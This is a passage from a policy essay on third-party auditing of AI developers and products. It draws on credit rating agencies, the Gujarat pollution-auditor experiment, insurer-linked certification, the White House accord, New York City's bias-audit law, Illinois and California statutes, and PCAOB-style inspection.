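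Other researchers dispute this. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and attributed the higher grades to unobserved differences between industries, not to competition. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had dominated, it required more financial strength than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. So competition doesn't always lower standards, but it seems more likely to when the client chooses the rater and readers can't tell a strict grade from a lenient one, as is the case with most AI ratings today.

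### The argument from reputation

A rater sells credibility, so inflating grades should eventually ruin its business. Partnoy calls this the "reputational capital" view and writes that it dominated academic thinking about credit agencies in the 1980s and 1990s.

The argument has some force when a rater has many small clients. Suppose a rater's business is worth $20 million, and inflating one client's grade would save a $50,000 fee. If the chance of exposure is 1 percent and exposure would destroy the business, the expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the fee. But if one client brings in $2 million, the expected loss exceeds the fee only when the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. An auditor of frontier developers has few possible clients, and each could account for a large part of its income.

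An auditor's exposure also depends on someone noticing that its grade was wrong, which may take months with an AI agent. By then the vendor may have changed the model, in which case the auditor could truthfully say that it examined a different version.

Partnoy thinks credit rating agencies prosper mainly because regulations require ratings. He points out that credit rating was a small and not very profitable business before regulators came to depend on it. He also warns policymakers against handing regulatory tasks to private bodies in other fields, because such arrangements are difficult to undo. A law that requires AI audits creates the same danger, because it guarantees customers for bad auditors as well as good ones.

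### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in heavily polluting industries there had to choose and pay an approved private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants and the regulator's cooperation. About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

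- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant could reward or punish its auditor.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements shortly afterwards, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Many false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let the plants pass.

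Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants during the same period and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old incentives, rather than a lack of skill or equipment, had caused the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator tended to reserve its heavy penalties for extreme violations, and honest reports made those violations visible. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

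Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have produced independent but lazy auditors. Back-checks might have been enough on their own, without central payment, or they might have led auditors to be careful only about the readings most likely to be checked.

The whole package would suit certification of AI agents, where there are many vendors and a growing number of audit firms. It would be harder to apply to frontier developers, because few auditors are qualified and a random draw might assign an information security specialist to a question about deceptive models. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of an audit, would work in both cases. If they cover one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor that falsifies 20 audits has an 88 percent chance of having at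 least one of them checked. Repeating an AI test is harder than remeasuring dust from a chimney, so the second team would need the same version of the model, the same settings and a clear rule for what counts as a failure.

### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Where this happens now | Main advantage | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | SOC 2, AIUC-1 | The client opens its records | The auditor can lose the client |
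| Users of the result | Subscriptions to cyber-security scores | The rater works for its readers | Readers can share results without paying, and the rater has little inside access |
| An insurer | American car-safety ratings | The payer loses money if the grade is wrong | Only insured losses count |
| A common pool | The Gujarat experiment | No client can reward or punish its auditor | Somebody has to run the pool fairly |
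| The state | UK AISI, CAISI | The work doesn't depend on sales | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |

A user won't pay for a test alone if it costs more than the results are worth to them. If testing an agent costs $200,000 and the results are worth $10,000 to each of 50 banks, the test is worth $500,000 in total, but no single bank will pay for it. A rater could cover the cost by selling the report to 40 of the banks for $5,000 each, provided they didn't pass it on.

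Users aren't always neutral either. A bank that has already installed the agent would like a good grade to show its regulator. Still, the ratings a company pays for can improve when a rater it doesn't pay also covers it. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency then paid by investors, started covering it. Unsolicited AI ratings by nonprofits may similarly improve paid audits, though nobody seems to have tested this. These nonprofits rely on donors instead of clients, and donors' opinions about AI could also influence the ratings.

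A common pool would let developers pay for audits through a levy while a public body chose the auditors. Illinois can already divide the cost of administering its AI safety law among large developers. It could use a similar fee to pay auditors, but under the current law each developer hires its own.

In state testing, a government can offer developers secure facilities and classified knowledge about weapons, but it can also keep unfavourable results secret for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting a national champion. For frontier developers, paying auditors from a pool and giving them the right to publish looks better than state or client payment alone. For ordinary products, client payment with random back-checks would be cheaper and probably good enough.

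### AIUC's link between certificate and insurance

AIUC insures the AI agents it certifies, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks. It would also learn from claims which failures cost the most and could test for them.

The strength of this incentive depends on the policy. Suppose a vendor is worth $60,000 a year to AIUC in certification fees and insurance profits, and its agent has a hidden weakness that adds a 5 percent chance of a claim each year. If the policy pays at most $1 million, the weakness costs AIUC no more than $50,000 a year on average, and certifying the agent is still profitable. If the policy pays up to $5 million, the cost could reach $250,000 a year, in which case AIUC would do better to refuse. If other insurers carried most of the risk, AIUC's incentive would be weaker.

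An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by charging a higher premium. That may be sensible insurance, but the bank sees only the certificate, so it may not learn that the agent is risky. Some harms never become claims, because the victims don't notice them or the policy excludes them. For example, the insurer pays nothing when a customer gets rude or useless answers for a year.

A subtler conflict arises after an incident, when paying the claim may require AIUC to admit that an agent it certified was unsafe, which is bad for certificate sales. The arrangement is better than certification by a company with no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't replace an independent check. AIUC could make a stronger case for the arrangement by publishing how often certified agents lead to claims, how large those claims are and how much of the loss AIUC bears.

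### The White House accord

The American government's main attempt to bring in outside auditors is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

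1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The design resembles financial auditing, and the last layer matters because managers can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But the accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcement and that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

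On December 3, the companies (the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI) agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each company will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by then.

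As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, give the auditor a narrow question and receive the report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but in the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire one "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model requires different evidence from judging a company's controls.

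The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

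Both articles come from people who sell audits, and strict entry rules would also protect established firms from new competitors. The details of their proposals therefore deserve scrutiny, but the underlying complaint is right. If a thorough audit takes ten times as long as a superficial one and both satisfy the accord, the superficial auditor can charge much less.

A company that broke its promise would pay no fine under the accord, but it would face bad publicity and might be sued if it had misled investors about the audit.

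### New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, an audit mandate that leaves much to the discretion of the companies it covers. The law forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

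The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by carrying more weight than any other factor. An employer whose managers consider the tool's score alongside other factors can conclude that the tool needs no audit.

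In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other 373 employers presumably used no such tool and so didn't break the law, but neither the researchers nor applicants could tell which ones. Publishing a bad audit could also invite a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers a reason to withhold it, so the 18 published audits may make the tools look better than they generally are.

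Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and applicants seldom know that software rejected them. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A mandate therefore needs an objective test of who must comply, a public list of the companies covered so that missing reports are visible, and an enforcer that looks for violations without waiting for complaints. The fines were also small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though they could accumulate daily.

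### What current laws require

| Law | Does it require outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not directly, though the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
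| EU Code of Practice for these models | Usually, for developers of the most capable models that sign it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | For some systems, including certain biometric ones, while many others need only self-assessment |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, a bias audit of certain hiring tools |

Advocates also pushed for audits in the California and New York laws, but neither final law required them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

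A developer that signs the EU's voluntary Code must get qualified independent evaluators to test its model unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its law, described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every year, an independent third party must audit each developer's compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must explain every departure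 from the law. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

These rules avoid two of New York City's mistakes. Revenue and computing power are harder to dispute than the weight a manager gives a score, and a missing report will be obvious because so few companies are covered. The fines are also larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

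In Illinois, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as firms did under the old Gujarat system. The audit may also be less demanding than it sounds, because a developer with a vague safety framework has less to violate.

A draft bill in Congress would greatly expand the Illinois idea, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

### Who is qualified to do the work

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The trade group NetChoice, which opposed the bill, called the audit requirement impossible to meet by 2028. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning in accounting, but nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for deciding whether a model could evade human control.

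Audits would need fewer people than these objections suggest. METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If a full audit took five times as much work, auditing ten developers every year would require 1,400 person-weeks a year, or about 30 full-time specialists. At $10,000 per person-week, each audit would cost $1.4 million, less than 0.3 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. The harder problem is finding 30 sufficiently skilled people who neither work for a developer nor hope to join one within a year.

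No single profession has all the skills an AI audit needs. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while auditors know how to examine internal controls and evidence. Limiting the work to accounting firms would exclude METR, and limiting it to AI specialists would exclude people who know how to detect a forged approval. Consortia like those Brundage and colleagues suggest would solve this, provided one named organisation is responsible for the conclusion.

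Accreditation could test some of this in advance, as it already does for ISO 42001 certifiers. But an accreditor needs a standard to test firms against. IAPP's *The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would require audits* describes the VET AI Act, a federal bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for third-party evaluators. Even with good guidelines, accreditation would show only that a firm can do honest work, not that it did so for a particular client.

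### Registration and inspection

California's Governor Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits after that date. Covered audits assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely commercial audit may not count. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

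California will have a register of auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, starting a year before California's register is due, but neither state has passed both an audit requirement and a register.

Credit ratings show that registering raters isn't enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers credit rating agencies and examines them every year. According to Partnoy, its examiners found many failures after the financial crisis, some in the same mortgage-related areas as before, but the SEC imposed little discipline. The examiners also didn't name the agencies responsible in their reports, so no agency's reputation suffered.

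The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a stronger model. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects samples of their audits, publishes reports on named firms and can fine or bar them. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't cut off its funding.

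There is some evidence that inspections help. Certain governments blocked the PCAOB from inspecting auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't, and found that the first group was more willing to report weaknesses in clients' controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. Inspection certainly hasn't made audits reliable, though. In 2024, the board's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed. (They choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.)

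Inspectors can also become close to the industry they inspect. Some of the board's staff moved to the accounting firm KPMG and helped it learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

An AI version of the PCAOB could be small. There would be perhaps ten frontier audits a year, so it could repeat part of every one instead of sampling. But it would recruit from the same few specialists as the auditors and developers, so the risk of capture would be greater than in accounting. Long waiting periods before inspectors could join a developer would reduce that risk but make recruitment harder. For ordinary AI products, there could be thousands of audit reports a year, so the board would need to sample. It could start by comparing reports for copied text, which would cost little.

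An oversight board can also be effective at enforcing the wrong standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A board would therefore do better to start with rules on independence, access, disclosure and record-keeping, which depend less on the state of the science.

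### Should raters be liable for mistakes?

If an auditor had to compensate customers who relied on a careless opinion, it would have a reason to be careful even when nobody inspected its work. American credit rating agencies have largely avoided such liability by arguing that their ratings are opinions protected as free speech. Partnoy considers the argument dubious and wants more private lawsuits.

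In 2010 Congress tried to increase credit rating agencies' liability by removing an exemption for ratings quoted in bond sale documents. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed securities, so sales stalled. Within days, the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. Partnoy sees this as the regulator defeating the will of Congress. The episode also shows that it is hard to impose liability on raters the market depends on.

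AI auditors might react similarly, by refusing difficult clients or hedging their opinions so heavily that the opinions become meaningless. A small nonprofit couldn't survive one large court judgment. Raters who grade developers without being asked face the opposite danger, that a developer will silence them by suing over a low grade.

Liability rules could treat these cases differently. A paid auditor that claims to have run 1,000 tests but ran only 100 should be liable to a bank that relied on the claim. An auditor that followed its stated method but missed an unknown weakness should not be liable, because otherwise nobody competent would take the job. Unsolicited raters who work honestly from public evidence also need protection from liability. Liability insurance for auditors would help compensate victims, and its price might give buyers another sign of which auditors insurers trust.

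Some proposals would instead reduce legal liability for developers that pass an assessment. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom promoted state laws that would give companies some legal immunity if they proved that they met safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). This would encourage developers to volunteer for assessment, but it would also make a pass far more valuable to them than to anyone reading it, which is when developers have the most reason to shop for a lenient assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A state that offers immunity should at least choose the assessor itself and withdraw the protection from any developer that concealed evidence.
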